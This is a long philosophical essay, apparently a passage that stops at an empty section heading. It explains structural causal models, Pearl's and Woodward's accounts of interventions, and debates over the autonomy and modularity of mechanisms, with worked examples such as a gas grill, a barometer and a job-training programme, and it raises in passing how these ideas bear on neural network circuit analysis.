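# Modularity and the Autonomy of Mechanisms in Interventionist Accounts of Causation, and What Neural Network Circuits Need

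## Structural equations, interventions and the causal Markov condition

A causal model describes mathematically what depends on what in a system, and can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of the system. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew up early causal models in the 1920s, and economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have developed them since. They matter especially to philosophers who hold an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y when changing X in the right way would change Y. Most of these philosophers add that a correct model is modular, meaning that one mechanism in the system can change while the others go on working as before. Researchers who explain the behaviour of an artificial neural network by a small part of it, called a circuit, make a similar assumption when they alter one component and watch the output.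 How much they have to assume depends on exactly what modularity means.

### Variables, equations and arrows

A variable stands for something that can take different values, such as whether a window breaks or how high a flame burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the subject with a gas grill, which it describes by seven variables. Gas connected, Igniter and Meat on each take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Gas knob, Gas level and Flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and Meat cooked runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three equations tie them together:

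- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each of these is a structural equation. It gives the value of the variable on the left for every combination of values of that variable's direct causes, which are on the right, including combinations that may never occur in practice. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects produces a graph, in which Gas level and Igniter point to Flame, and Flame and Meat on point to Meat cooked. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The four variables without equations (the connection, the knob, the igniter and the presence of meat) get their values from outside the model.

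The equations in such a model hold only under background conditions that the modeller leaves unstated, such as enough oxygen for a flame. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If the modeller left out Gas level, the knob would become a direct cause of the flame.

A structural equation also has a direction, which an ordinary equation lacks. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a Wright-style equation, y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of one of its symptoms. Algebraically, this is equivalent to x = (y − u)/β. But read as a structural equation, the rearranged version would make the disease depend on the symptom, which would imply that relieving a fever cures the infection causing it.

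The u in Wright's equation is an error term. It stands for all the causes of the symptom that the model leaves out, and it accounts for any gap between the symptom's actual severity and what the disease alone would lead one to expect. In general form, each variable is some function of its parents and its own error term. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. A person's education and motivation (L) affect whether that person enrols (A), and L and A together affect whether the person later finds work (Y):

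- L = f_L(ε_L)
- A = f_A(L, ε_A)
- Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y)

Each f is a function that the modeller need not specify, and each ε is an error term. The equations allow the error terms to be correlated. Modellers often assume that they are independent, but as Wang and colleagues stress, this is an extra assumption.

### Replacing one equation

Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the cook has pressed the igniter and the meat is on. The equations then give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Now someone intervenes to hold the flame at low regardless of the gas level, perhaps by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation Flame = Gas level × Igniter with Flame = 1 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The gas level is still 3 in the new solution, but the meat is rare. In the graph, the arrows into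 Flame disappear and those out of it remain, so the intervention affects the meat but not the gas level.

This is a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a value and cuts it off from its usual causes. A soft intervention alters how a variable depends on its causes without cutting it off from them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models, researchers test whether more income keeps parolees from reoffending by making regular cash payments to a random half of them. The payments raise income, but savings, job training and help from relatives still affect it.

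Interventions also define the arrows. Gas level is a parent of Flame because changing the gas level changes the flame when all the other variables are fixed in at least one way. Setting the igniter to 1 is enough to justify the arrow, even though the flame stays off at any gas level when the igniter is set to 0.

This content goes beyond any pattern in the data, because two models can fit the same data and disagree about interventions. Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where a, b and c are all nonzero and U and V are error terms. X then affects Z both directly and through Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. If this equation replaces the original one for Z, the new pair has the same solutions as the original and implies the same correlations among X, Y and Z. But an intervention on Y changes Z only in the original pair,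 because Y does not appear in the new equation for Z. For an interventionist, the correct pair is the one that correctly predicts the result of that intervention.

### Seeing and setting

Observing a variable and changing it require different notation. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses, has three variables: atmospheric pressure (Z), the reading of a barometer (X) and the occurrence of a storm (Y). Pressure affects both the reading and the storm, and neither affects the other. Someone who sees a low reading has good reason to expect a storm, because the reading is evidence of low pressure. So P(Y | X = x), the probability of a storm given that the reading is x, differs from P(Y), the probability of a storm when the reading is unknown.

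Someone who turns the needle to "low" by hand has no such reason to expect a storm. Woodward (1997) notes in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that moving the dial is not a way to cause or prevent a storm. Pearl writes the probability in this second case as P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when an intervention sets X to x. In the model, the intervention replaces the equation that ties the reading to the pressure. The reading then carries no information about the pressure, so P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y).

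The do-operator added something new to the mathematics. Pearl points out that the probability calculus cannot express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. Conditional probabilities can measure how strongly the two are associated, but the same joint distribution is compatible with influence in either direction or with none. So every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data alone cannot test.

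### Which changes count as interventions

Replacing an equation on paper is easy, but in the world a person or process has to make the change, and a badly made change can ruin the test. For example, an experimenter who is free to put a barometer needle anywhere might look at the pressure first and set the needle to match. The reading would still predict storms, and an onlooker might conclude that barometers cause bad weather. James Woodward, the philosopher who has done most to develop the interventionist account, therefore places conditions on the process that makes the change. There are four in the version he developed partly with Christopher Hitchcock, where I is the process, X is the variable it changes, and Y is the possible effect being tested.

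- **M1.** I alone fixes the value of X. A hand that merely nudges the needle, while the pressure still moves it, fails this condition.
- **M2.** I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- **M3.** Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who consults the pressure first breaks this condition, since the pressure then drives both the hand and the storm.
- **M4.** I leaves every other cause of Y at the value it had, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

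The placebo effect shows why M2 is needed. Suppose an experimenter gives an inert drug to one group of patients, and they recover more often than the rest because the experience of being treated helps them. The experimenter's act causes both that experience and the ingestion of the drug, so ingestion is correlated with recovery without causing it, and this can happen even when M3 holds. A randomised trial with a dummy pill deals with most of these problems. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, and both groups have the experience of being treated.

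None of the four conditions requires a human agent, so a natural process with the right causal history counts as an intervention. A careless experiment does not. The conditions are themselves causal, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this circularity but argues that it is harmless, because an investigator checking whether I is an intervention on X needs to know about I and the other causes of Y, but need not already know whether X causes Y.

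Woodward and Pearl disagree on this point. For Pearl, an intervention on X leaves every mechanism intact except the one that used to fix X, including any mechanism from X to Y. Woodward worries that a definition that mentions the link from X to Y can hardly be used to explain what that link is. His own wording has changed, though. His 1997 definition required that I not change the causal relationships between Y and its causes other than X, while M4 concerns only the values of those other causes. A process could leave all those values unchanged and still alter how Y responds to them. Whether the definition of an intervention rules this out, or its absence has to be a separate fact about the system, matters a good deal in what follows.

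### The causal Markov condition

The remaining tool connects the arrows with probabilities. The barometer would serve, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models has a common-cause example with numbers. A woman called Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, at 90% for each, against 10% for each on other days. Bananas have no effect on migraines, or migraines on bananas. Over 1,000 typical days the counts come out as follows:

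| Kind of day | Days | Days with a migraine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient, banana | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Deficient, no banana | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Not deficient, banana | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Not deficient, no banana | 720 | 72 | 10% |
| All days with a banana | 260 | 170 | 65% |
| All days without a banana | 740 | 90 | 12% |

In the last two rows, a migraine is more likely with a banana than without one. But among the deficient days alone, it is exactly as likely either way, and the same holds among the other days. Once we know the potassium level, knowing whether a banana was eaten doesn't help predict a migraine. Philosophers, following Hans Reichenbach, say that the deficiency screens off the banana from the migraine.

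The causal Markov condition generalises this. Take a set of variables and the acyclic graph of direct causes among them. For every variable X in the set, and every group **Y** of variables in the set that contains neither X itself nor anything X affects, directly or indirectly,

P(X | parents of X, **Y**) = P(X | parents of X).

Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is statistically independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. The condition also applies to variables that are not common causes. If W affects X and X affects Y, then X screens off W from Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* notes that X would also screen off Y from any other effect that W has on a separate branch, though X is not a common cause of the two.

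In an equivalent form of the condition, the probability of any complete state of the system is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For Cheryl, with K for deficiency, B for banana and M for migraine, the product is P(K) × P(B | K) × P(M | K). This form makes it easy to calculate the effect of an intervention. If Cheryl's doctor made her eat a banana every day, the factor P(B | K) would drop out and the other two would stay. She would have migraines on 90% of her 200 deficient days and on 10% of the other 800, which makes 260 days in 1,000, or 26%. Banning bananas would also give 26%, so neither intervention would change the probability of a migraine, even though observing that she has eaten a banana raises it to 65%.

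Whether the condition holds depends on which variables the model includes. If potassium is left out, bananas and migraines are correlated, but no arrow joins them and no variable in the model screens one off from the other. The condition also fails for variables that overlap by definition. If q, r and s are unrelated quantities, then q + r and r + s are correlated because both contain r, though neither causes the other. Measuring a variable too coarsely can also make the condition fail. If potassium is recorded only as high or low, but the exact level matters, then a banana still carries some information about the level, and so about the migraine.

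Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds in any acyclic system of structural equations whose error terms are independent. The theorem does not cover Cheryl's case when potassium is left out, because potassium is then part of both error terms. It also does not cover the rewritten pair of equations for X, Y and Z, in which W contains U. Nor does it establish how the condition relates to intervention. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the condition. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, rejects their proof as invalid.

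The calculation for Cheryl deleted one factor and kept the other two, and the one for the grill removed the equation for the flame and kept the equation for the meat. Algebra does not guarantee that a real grill behaves this way. If burning kerosene coated the meat in soot that kept out the heat, a low kerosene flame would leave it raw where a low gas flame would have cooked it rare, and the equation for Meat cooked would fail just when someone relied on it. Pearl rules this out by assuming that the mechanisms in a correct model are autonomous, so that changing one leaves the others intact. This raises the question of what must be true of a system for such a change to make sense.

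## Pearl's autonomy of mechanisms

The idea that one mechanism can change while the others keep working comes from econometrics. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch introduced the term "autonomy" around 1930, and his student Trygve Haavelmo developed the concept in the 1940s. They wanted to know which economic relations would still hold after a government or a bank acted on them, since even a relation that has held for decades may then fail.

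### Relations that last and relations that break

Haavelmo (1944) explains autonomy with a car in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his *Probability Approach in Econometrics*. Someone who drives the car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the gas pedal might find a very exact relation. The driver could use it to drive at any chosen speed but would learn nothing from it about how a car works, and the relation could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. In Haavelmo's terms, it has very little autonomy because it depends on many other relations also holding, some of them only temporarily. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy because they describe how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens in the others.

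A relation with little autonomy can still be causal. Cartwright points out in *A Case Study in Realism* that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, even though it would stop doing so if someone rearranged the engine.

Haavelmo's autonomy comes in degrees. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures that an economy might plausibly have, where a structure is a complete system of equations. Haavelmo calls a relation confluent if economists derive it by combining several others. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations it came from, and is usually less so.

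Confluent relations can mislead. In a simplified version of the economist Knut Wicksell's theory, prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit, and fall when they lend less. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so it pushes prices down. Suppose that for some years banks raise the rate for as long as lending exceeds deposits, and lower it for as long as deposits exceed lending. The interest rate and the price level then rise and fall together, in exact proportion. An economist with only these data might wrongly conclude that a higher rate raises prices. The pattern depends on the banks' rule and would disappear as soon as they changed it.

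Haavelmo insists that no formal test can show which relation to rely on. Two equations of exactly the same form can differ in autonomy if they belong to different models. To choose between them, an economist has to know something about the economy.

*Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer 2011) describes Frisch's geometrical explanation of why data alone do not reveal the underlying relations. Suppose three variables obey two relations, each of which is a plane in three-dimensional space. Every observation then falls on the line where the planes meet. Since infinitely many other pairs of planes meet in the same line, we cannot recover the original two from the observations. Random errors scatter the points around the line, and a statistician can always fit a plane to the scatter, but the errors alone determine which plane it is. Frisch thought much of the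 statistical economics of his day was nonsense for this reason. An experimenter could avoid the problem by breaking one relation and observing what happened to the other, but economists can rarely do that.

Economists came to use "autonomy" in two senses. At a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Tjalling Koopmans asked whether equations would keep their autonomy if economists moved from one type of model to another. In reply, Herman Wold distinguished Frisch's original sense, in which something such as a parameter stays the same when other things change, from Koopmans's, in which a modeller can take a relation out of one model and insert it in another. Later textbooks mostly dropped the idea. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, attributes this to their habit of treating a theoretical model as a correct structural model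 from the start.

### One mechanism for each equation

Pearl's procedure relies on autonomy in Koopmans's sense, since he takes equations out of one model and uses them in another. Pearl (2014), *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the procedure to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo. Haavelmo imagined a government that uses spending and taxes to hold national income at a fixed level. To predict consumption under this policy, he added an adjustable term for government spending to the income equation and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Wold simplified this by deleting the equation for the controlled variable, and the do-operator descends from their version.

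Pearl generalises the procedure by taking each equation in a structural model to represent a distinct mechanism and assuming that an intervention disables only the mechanism of the variable it sets. The equations that remain after any set of interventions therefore form a correct model, in which the variables that have lost their equations get their values from outside. The gas grill model has three equations, and a modeller can keep or remove each of them, so it represents eight models. These range from one with no interventions to one in which someone sets the gas level, the flame and the state of the meat by hand. An ordinary system of simultaneous equations does not imply that some of its equations would still hold if others were removed by an intervention, since it only describes the values that satisfy all the equations at once.

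In Haavelmo's terms, Pearl assumes that each equation is autonomous with respect to a specific class of changes, the replacement of any of the other equations in the model. Autonomy is then all-or-nothing rather than a matter of degree, but it still depends on which equations the modeller has written down.

Pearl illustrates the difference between structural and ordinary equations with supply and demand. Household demand for a product (Q) depends on its price (P) and on household income (I). The price depends on demand and on the wages of the workers who make the product (W):

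- Q = b₁P + d₁I + U₁
- P = b₂Q + d₂W + U₂

Here b₁, b₂, d₁ and d₂ are constants, and U₁ and U₂ are error terms. Unlike the grill's graph, this one contains a loop, because price and demand affect each other, but the rule for interventions is the same.

A made-up example shows what can be lost by solving the equations. Without error terms, suppose the equations are Q = −2P + I and P = 0.5Q + W. If income is 100 and wages are 10, the price is 30 and households want 40 units. Solving the pair for Q and P gives two new equations, Q = 0.5I − W and P = 0.25I + 0.5W. Both pairs have the same solution for any values of I and W, so no data on the undisturbed market could distinguish them.

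Now the government fixes the price at 20, so P = 20 replaces the second equation in both pairs. The first equation of the original pair then gives a demand of −40 + 100 = 60, but the first equation of the solved pair still gives 40, as if households ignored the price. The solved equation gives the wrong demand because it still includes wages, which affect demand only through the price and so have no effect once the government fixes it. Each solved equation is confluent because it mixes the households' behaviour with the producers'.

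A soft intervention also distinguishes the two pairs of equations. Suppose a tax of 20 per unit changes the price equation to P = 0.5Q + W + 20. The price rises to 40 and demand falls to 20. The original demand equation still holds, since −80 + 100 = 20, but both solved equations fail, although only one mechanism has changed. Haavelmo had pointed out that, for any number of equations, replacing one of the original equations leaves the rest in place by definition but in general changes the whole solved system.

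Autonomy also gives a coefficient like the −2 its meaning. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth disagreed about how to interpret such coefficients. Goldberger read them as describing what would happen to one variable if someone fixed the other. Wermuth objected that when two variables affect each other, the coefficient does not match the average value of one given an observed value of the other. Pearl thinks both were right, because the coefficient has no meaning as a property of the observed distribution but does give the slope of demand under do(P = p). Goldberger's reading needs autonomy because it assumes that households would keep following the same demand equation if someone else fixed the price.

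### Deriving the formula for an intervention

The calculation for Cheryl's bananas and migraines is an instance of a general formula, the truncated factorisation, which follows from autonomy and independent error terms. The three equations of the job-training example show how. Let L be 1 for people who are motivated, A be 1 for people who enrol, and Y be 1 for people who find work, and assume that the three error terms are independent.

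1. With independent error terms, the probability of any combination of values is P(l, a, y) = P(l) × P(a | l) × P(y | l, a). Each factor comes from one equation. For instance, P(y | l, a) is the probability that ε_Y takes a value for which f_Y(l, a, ε_Y) equals y.
2. An official now enrols everyone, which replaces the equation for A with A = 1.
3. This step uses autonomy. By assumption, f_L and f_Y are the same functions as before, and ε_L and ε_Y have the same distributions as before and are still independent. So P(l) and P(y | l, a) keep their old values.
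4. In the new model A is always 1, so the factor P(a | l) gives way to a factor of 1 when a = 1 and 0 otherwise. The result is P(l, y | do(A = 1)) = P(l) × P(y | l, A = 1).

For any number of variables X₁ to Xₙ, the same reasoning gives

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xᵢ = x)) = the product of P(xⱼ | parents of Xⱼ) over every j except i,

for all combinations in which Xᵢ equals x, and 0 for all others. Everything on the right-hand side describes the system before the intervention. This is why the formula is so useful: it turns data from an undisturbed system into a prediction about a disturbed one.

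Suppose 1,000 people had these (invented) results before the official stepped in:

| Motivated | Enrolled | People | Found work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| No | Yes | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| No | No | 450 | 90 | 20% |

Of the 450 people who enrolled, 300 found work, or 67%. Of the 550 who did not, 150 found work, or 27%. But motivated people were more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrolled, so the gap of about 39 percentage points exaggerates the effect of the training. The formula estimates the effect of enrolling everyone by applying the 80% rate to all 400 motivated people and the 40% rate to all 600 others, which gives 320 + 240 = 560 people in work, or 56%. If nobody could enrol, the figure would be 240 + 120 = 360, or 36%. The training therefore raises employment by 20 points.

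Step 3 could easily be false here. The programme used to teach 450 people, and now it must teach 1,000. If crowded classes halved the benefit of training, 70% of the motivated people and 30% of the others would find work, for a total of 460 instead of 560. Replacing the equation for enrolment would then also change the equation for employment. The official could not tell this from the table, because all its figures come from a time when the classes were small.

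### What keeps mechanisms separate

The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem for large models of the economy in 1976. He argued that these models predicted poorly because a change of policy can alter the equations that economists use to predict its effects. Pearl answers that in such cases the analyst has asked the wrong question. Enrolling everyone in crowded classes is a wider change than do(A = 1) because it has a side effect. The analyst should include that side effect in the model, by adding class size as a variable, and ask about the wider change.

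This is good practical advice, but it means that a failed prediction always counts against a particular model or question, and never against the principle that a correct model has autonomous equations. The advice also doesn't explain what in the world keeps one mechanism separate from another. Pearl's theory starts from mechanisms and uses them to define other things, including counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. To determine whether a particular man would have found work if he had enrolled, Pearl replaces the equation for A with A = 1, keeps the man's own error terms, and solves for Y.

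The autonomy of a mechanism may rest on a stable causal power. Economists estimate the effect of price on demand under one arrangement of the rest of the economy, then use the estimate to predict what will happen under another. Cartwright argues that this makes sense only if the coefficient measures a capacity that price keeps from one situation to the next. Such a capacity would explain why a particular demand equation is autonomous. But the capacity would not show that every causal system divides into separate mechanisms, and in *Modularity* Cartwright denies that every system does.

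Many philosophers prefer to run Pearl's definition in reverse. On their view, a structural model is correct when the right counterfactuals are true. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, argues that this cannot secure autonomy. His example is a captain who can order a rifleman to shoot a deserter. The rifleman fires if and only if the captain gives the order, and the deserter dies if and only if the rifleman fires. In fact the captain stays silent. For the model to be correct on the counterfactual view, several claims must be true, including these two:

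- If the captain had given the order, the deserter would have died.
- If the captain had given the order and the rifleman had not fired, the deserter would have lived.

Suppose that someone intervenes and makes the captain give the order. For the second equation to hold, the deserter's fate must still depend on the rifleman then. This requires a nested counterfactual: if the captain had given the order, it would have been true that the deserter would live if the rifleman held his fire. The nested claim does not follow from the second claim on the list, though the two sound alike. Philosophers usually test a counterfactual by taking the possible situations where its "if" clause is true and looking at those most like the actual one. The captain is silent in the actual situation, so the situations most like it need not be the ones most like a situation where he has given the order. Every claim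 on the list could therefore be true even if the deserter's fate stopped depending on the rifleman once someone intervened on the captain.

Adding the nested counterfactuals to the list only postpones the problem, because nothing guarantees that they will remain true after the intervention. Interventions can follow one another without limit, as when the captain gives the order, withdraws it and gives it again. Gallow concludes that no finite list of counterfactuals can guarantee even weak modularity, his term for the requirement that the remaining equations still give the right values after an intervention. He thinks a correct model must meet a stronger requirement, that the remaining equations still describe what determines what, since an equation could give the right values by accident.

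Gallow's own proposal starts from laws. An equation for a variable is correct when, throughout some suitable range of possible situations, the values of the variable's parents determine its value. He calls this range the variable's causal field, after a similar idea of J. L. Mackie's. The field must also be closed, meaning that if we start from any situation in it and suppose that the model's other variables take different values, we stay inside it. From this he proves that the equation remains correct after any number of interventions on the other variables.

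The proposal also gives a test for interventions. An intervention on a variable takes us outside that variable's field and keeps us inside the field of every other variable that has an equation. Suppose there is a second rifleman, who also fires if and only if the captain gives the order. A bribe that persuades the captain to give the order makes the first rifleman fire through the usual mechanism, so it is not an intervention on whether he fires. A bullet-proof screen may also make him fire, if the captain has no wish to kill the deserter but is happy to let his men shoot. But the screen disrupts the mechanism from the shots to the death, so it counts as an intervention on the death.

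How much this explains is open to doubt, because the closure requirement comes close to stating what autonomy was supposed to add. The proof also assumes that for any variables and any values, some possible intervention sets the variables to those values. In the crowded programme, the equation for employment would have no closed field, and Gallow would have to call the model incorrect. His account defines autonomy precisely and gives a reason to treat it as part of a model's correctness, but it does not settle whether a given economy or machine has a correct model in these variables. It also covers only deterministic relations, so it does not address the part of step 3 about the distributions of error terms.

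### Interventions that leave the model alone

The economist Stephen LeRoy objects to representing interventions by altering equations. In *Reconsidering Causation*, LeRoy (2024) works in the tradition of the Cowles Commission, the American research group that built on Haavelmo's ideas after the Second World War, but he thinks its members were wrong to represent interventions this way. If the analyst deletes a different equation for each causal question, the model depends on the question, and LeRoy thinks a model should be fixed before anyone asks one. He represents an intervention as a change in an external variable, whose value comes from outside the model. All the equations stay in place, and the analyst compares the solutions before and after the change.

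This changes what counts as an effect. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are determined inside the model and x₁ and x₂ outside it, with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = 2y₁ + 3x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises y₁ by 1 and y₂ by 2. Raising x₂ by 1 also raises y₁ by 1, but it raises y₂ by 5, because x₂ also affects y₂ directly. For Pearl, the effect of raising y₁ by 1 is 2, since the intervention cuts y₁ off from both external variables. For LeRoy, the effect of y₁ on y₂ has no single value until the analyst specifies how y₁ changes. He calls causation implementation-neutral when every way of producing the same change in the cause has the same effect. In this example causation is only conditional, and 2 is the effect of raising y₁ by 1 with x₂ held constant.

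The conditional figure may still be the one people need. LeRoy imagines a family deciding whether to send a child to an expensive university. The family's income affects both the decision and the child's later earnings. But the family knows its income, so it wants to know what difference the university would make given that income.

LeRoy holds that his method loses no generality, because a modeller can always add an external "shift variable" to represent an intervention. For the training programme this could be a switch, S. When S is 0, enrolment follows its usual equation, and when S is 1, everyone enrols. Turning the switch on gives the same 56% as Pearl's formula without replacing any equation, but only if S does not appear in the equation for employment. If classes become crowded, S belongs in that equation. LeRoy's method therefore still needs the assumption in step 3, now in the form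 that S enters only the equation for enrolment.

LeRoy would not regard this as a special problem about causation. He holds that when an equation supposedly changes, the modeller has treated as a constant something that should have been a variable. That is close to Pearl's answer to Lucas, but Pearl can ask about do(A = 1) without specifying what brings it about, while LeRoy requires the modeller to include the source of the change in the model. LeRoy is closer here to Woodward, whose definition of an intervention on X also begins with a separate process I that changes X.

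## Hausman and Woodward's modularity requirement

Woodward treats an intervention as a separate process in the world, so he also has to state what that process leaves unchanged. He and Daniel Hausman did this in 1999, under the name of modularity. They require that when interventions set any group of variables in a system of structural equations to values within some range, the equations for all the other variables continue to hold.

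In the grill model, if the set contains both Gas level and Flame, only the equation for Meat cooked must still hold. Turning the knob overrides no equation, so all three must still hold. The requirement applies to every set, from single variables to all seven.

Pearl would keep the same equations in each case. But his do-operator can set a variable to any value, whereas Hausman and Woodward require only some range of values.

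### Why only some range

Few real relations would hold under every intervention. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension, but a large enough extension permanently deforms it. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, gives this example along with gears, which turn one another in a fixed ratio only while they stay rigid. If modularity required relations to hold for all values, no model containing a spring or a gear could be modular. Woodward thinks a relation can be causal without holding everywhere, because people can use it for control wherever it does hold.

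The qualifier also makes the requirement weaker than it may sound, because the range could be very narrow. A system that meets the requirement can still give wrong predictions when a variable is set outside that range. The range must also include values that the variable would not have taken without the intervention, or almost any equation would pass.

Restricting a variable's values does not help with every failure. In the training programme, enrolment has only two values. Enrolling one extra person would leave the employment equation intact, while enrolling 550 would break it, though each person's enrolment is set to 1 in both cases. The modeller would also have to restrict the circumstances of the intervention.

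### Level invariance

Hausman and Woodward also use a narrower condition, level invariance, which concerns one equation at a time. An equation is level-invariant if it continues to hold when interventions set the variables on its own right-hand side. As with modularity, the modeller has to specify a range.

Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, use the barometer and the storm to show how the modularity condition exposes a spurious equation. Solving the barometer's equation for pressure and substituting into the storm's equation gives an equation with the storm on the left and the barometer reading on the right. This equation holds as long as nobody interferes. But it fails if the barometer explodes while the pressure stays the same, because the reading changes without any change in the weather.

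A system can pass this test equation by equation and still not be modular. The two pairs of equations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability show why, once the letters have numbers. Let the true pair be

- Y = 2X + U
- Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = X + 3(2X + U) + V. This simplifies to Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. The substituted pair is therefore

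- Y = 2X + U
- Z = 7X + W

Both pairs fit the same data. For example, if X, U and V are independent, each with variance 1, both pairs imply a covariance of 7 between X and Z and of 17 between Y and Z. If someone intervenes to set Y to 0, the true equation for Z becomes Z = X + V, while the substituted one remains Z = 7X + W.

| X | U | V | Z with no intervention | Z when Y is set to 0 | Z predicted by the substituted pair when Y is set to 0 |
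|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 17 |

In the first two rows, one more unit of X adds 7 to Z without an intervention, but only 1 when an intervention holds Y at 0. The coefficient of 7 is the sum of a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 2 × 3 = 6 through Y, and the intervention removes the indirect effect. In Haavelmo's terms, the substituted equation is confluent.

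The range qualifier does not make the substituted pair modular. If an intervention sets Y to any constant, the coefficient on X is 1. The equation Z = 7X + W gives the right answer only when that constant happens to equal 2X + U, the value Y would have had without the intervention.

Yet both equations in the substituted pair are level-invariant. Apart from the error terms, X is the only variable on the right-hand side of either. If someone sets X to 5, then Y is 10 + U and Z is 35 + W. The equation for Z fails only when an experimenter sets Y, which does not appear on its right-hand side.

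In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2007), Nancy Cartwright accepts Hausman and Woodward's claim that level-invariant equations are true causal laws, and values it as a way to test causal hypotheses. She has also proved a version of it. Given some axioms about causal laws, an equation that follows from a set of such laws is itself a causal law if and only if it is level-invariant.

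One of the axioms allows substitution. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, then replacing Y in the law for Z by its own causes gives another causal law. On this view Z = 7X + W is a law, and there is a good reason to accept that, because raising X by 1 raises Z by 7. Cartwright and Efstathiou defend the axiom by noting that rejecting it means believing in a "last" law that operates just before the effect. If causation is continuous in time, there may be no such law.

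The two sides are partly answering different questions. The coefficient of 7 is correct as the total effect of X on Z, but the substituted pair misdescribes how X, Y and Z are related because it leaves out the effect of Y on Z. Modularity also tests for such omissions from the system, while level invariance tests only what an equation includes.

Cartwright and Efstathiou make a related distinction between finding causes and using them. They regard level invariance as a reliable way to find causes, and modularity as Woodward's attempt to guarantee that causal knowledge is useful. But they doubt that either condition protects a prediction against changes in the background structure that makes a causal law hold. Their example comes from John Stuart Mill's essay on the subjection of women. Many of Mill's opponents believed that being a woman made a person a poor leader. Cartwright and Efstathiou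 suggest that such a relation could have held for centuries, through many changes in the other causes of leadership, and still have disappeared once women had the upbringing and education of middle-class men.

### What an intervention may disturb

Modularity is a substantive requirement only if an intervention on one variable could, in principle, stop the equation for another variable from holding. Pearl's definition of an intervention rules this out, because an action that disturbs any mechanism besides the one for X does not count as an intervention on X.

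Woodward objects that this makes the definition circular for anyone who wants to explain causation in terms of interventions. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug speeds recovery, which they take to mean that patients would recover faster if an intervention gave them the drug. The intervention must not disturb the mechanism from the drug to recovery, if there is one. If the patients who get the drug recover no faster than the others, either the drug does nothing or the way the researchers gave it destroyed the mechanism by which it works. To show that they had carried out an intervention, the researchers would have to rule out the second possibility, which requires knowing about the relation they set out to investigate.

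The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people do learn about causes from experiments. It is hard to see how they could if they had to know in advance how X affects Y. Conditions M1 to M4 avoid this problem because researchers can check them without knowing whether X affects Y.

The complaint does little damage to Pearl's theory, which takes mechanisms as basic and does not try to define them by interventions. But it affects how much an experiment can show about modularity. Suppose someone believes the substituted pair, and an experimenter sets Y to 0 and finds that the coefficient on X has dropped from 7 to 1. Under Pearl's definition, the believer could reply that the experimenter disturbed the mechanism for Z and so did not intervene on Y. M1 to M4 make this reply harder, because the believer would have to find a route by which the experimenter's action reached Z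 without going through Y.

The exact wording of the definition of an intervention matters because part of modularity would again be true by definition if Woodward had kept his 1997 clause, which forbade an intervention on X from changing how Y depends on its other causes. Cartwright finds that Hausman and Woodward use several senses of "intervention" and of "invariance" in their 1999 paper, and sometimes switch between them without saying so. She suspects they do so because they each started with different standard cases in mind.

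Woodward also measures the effect of an intervention differently from Pearl. Suppose Y = 2X + U and U = 1. Setting X to 3 makes Y 7, but 1 of the 7 comes from U, so Pearl's P(Y | do(X = 3)) describes the combined result of both causes. Woodward prefers to compare two interventions. Setting X to 3 instead of 2 raises Y from 5 to 7, and X alone accounts for that difference. When causes interact, as in Y = X × U, the difference depends on U, so Woodward defines the effect relative to a particular background.

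### The versions for probabilities

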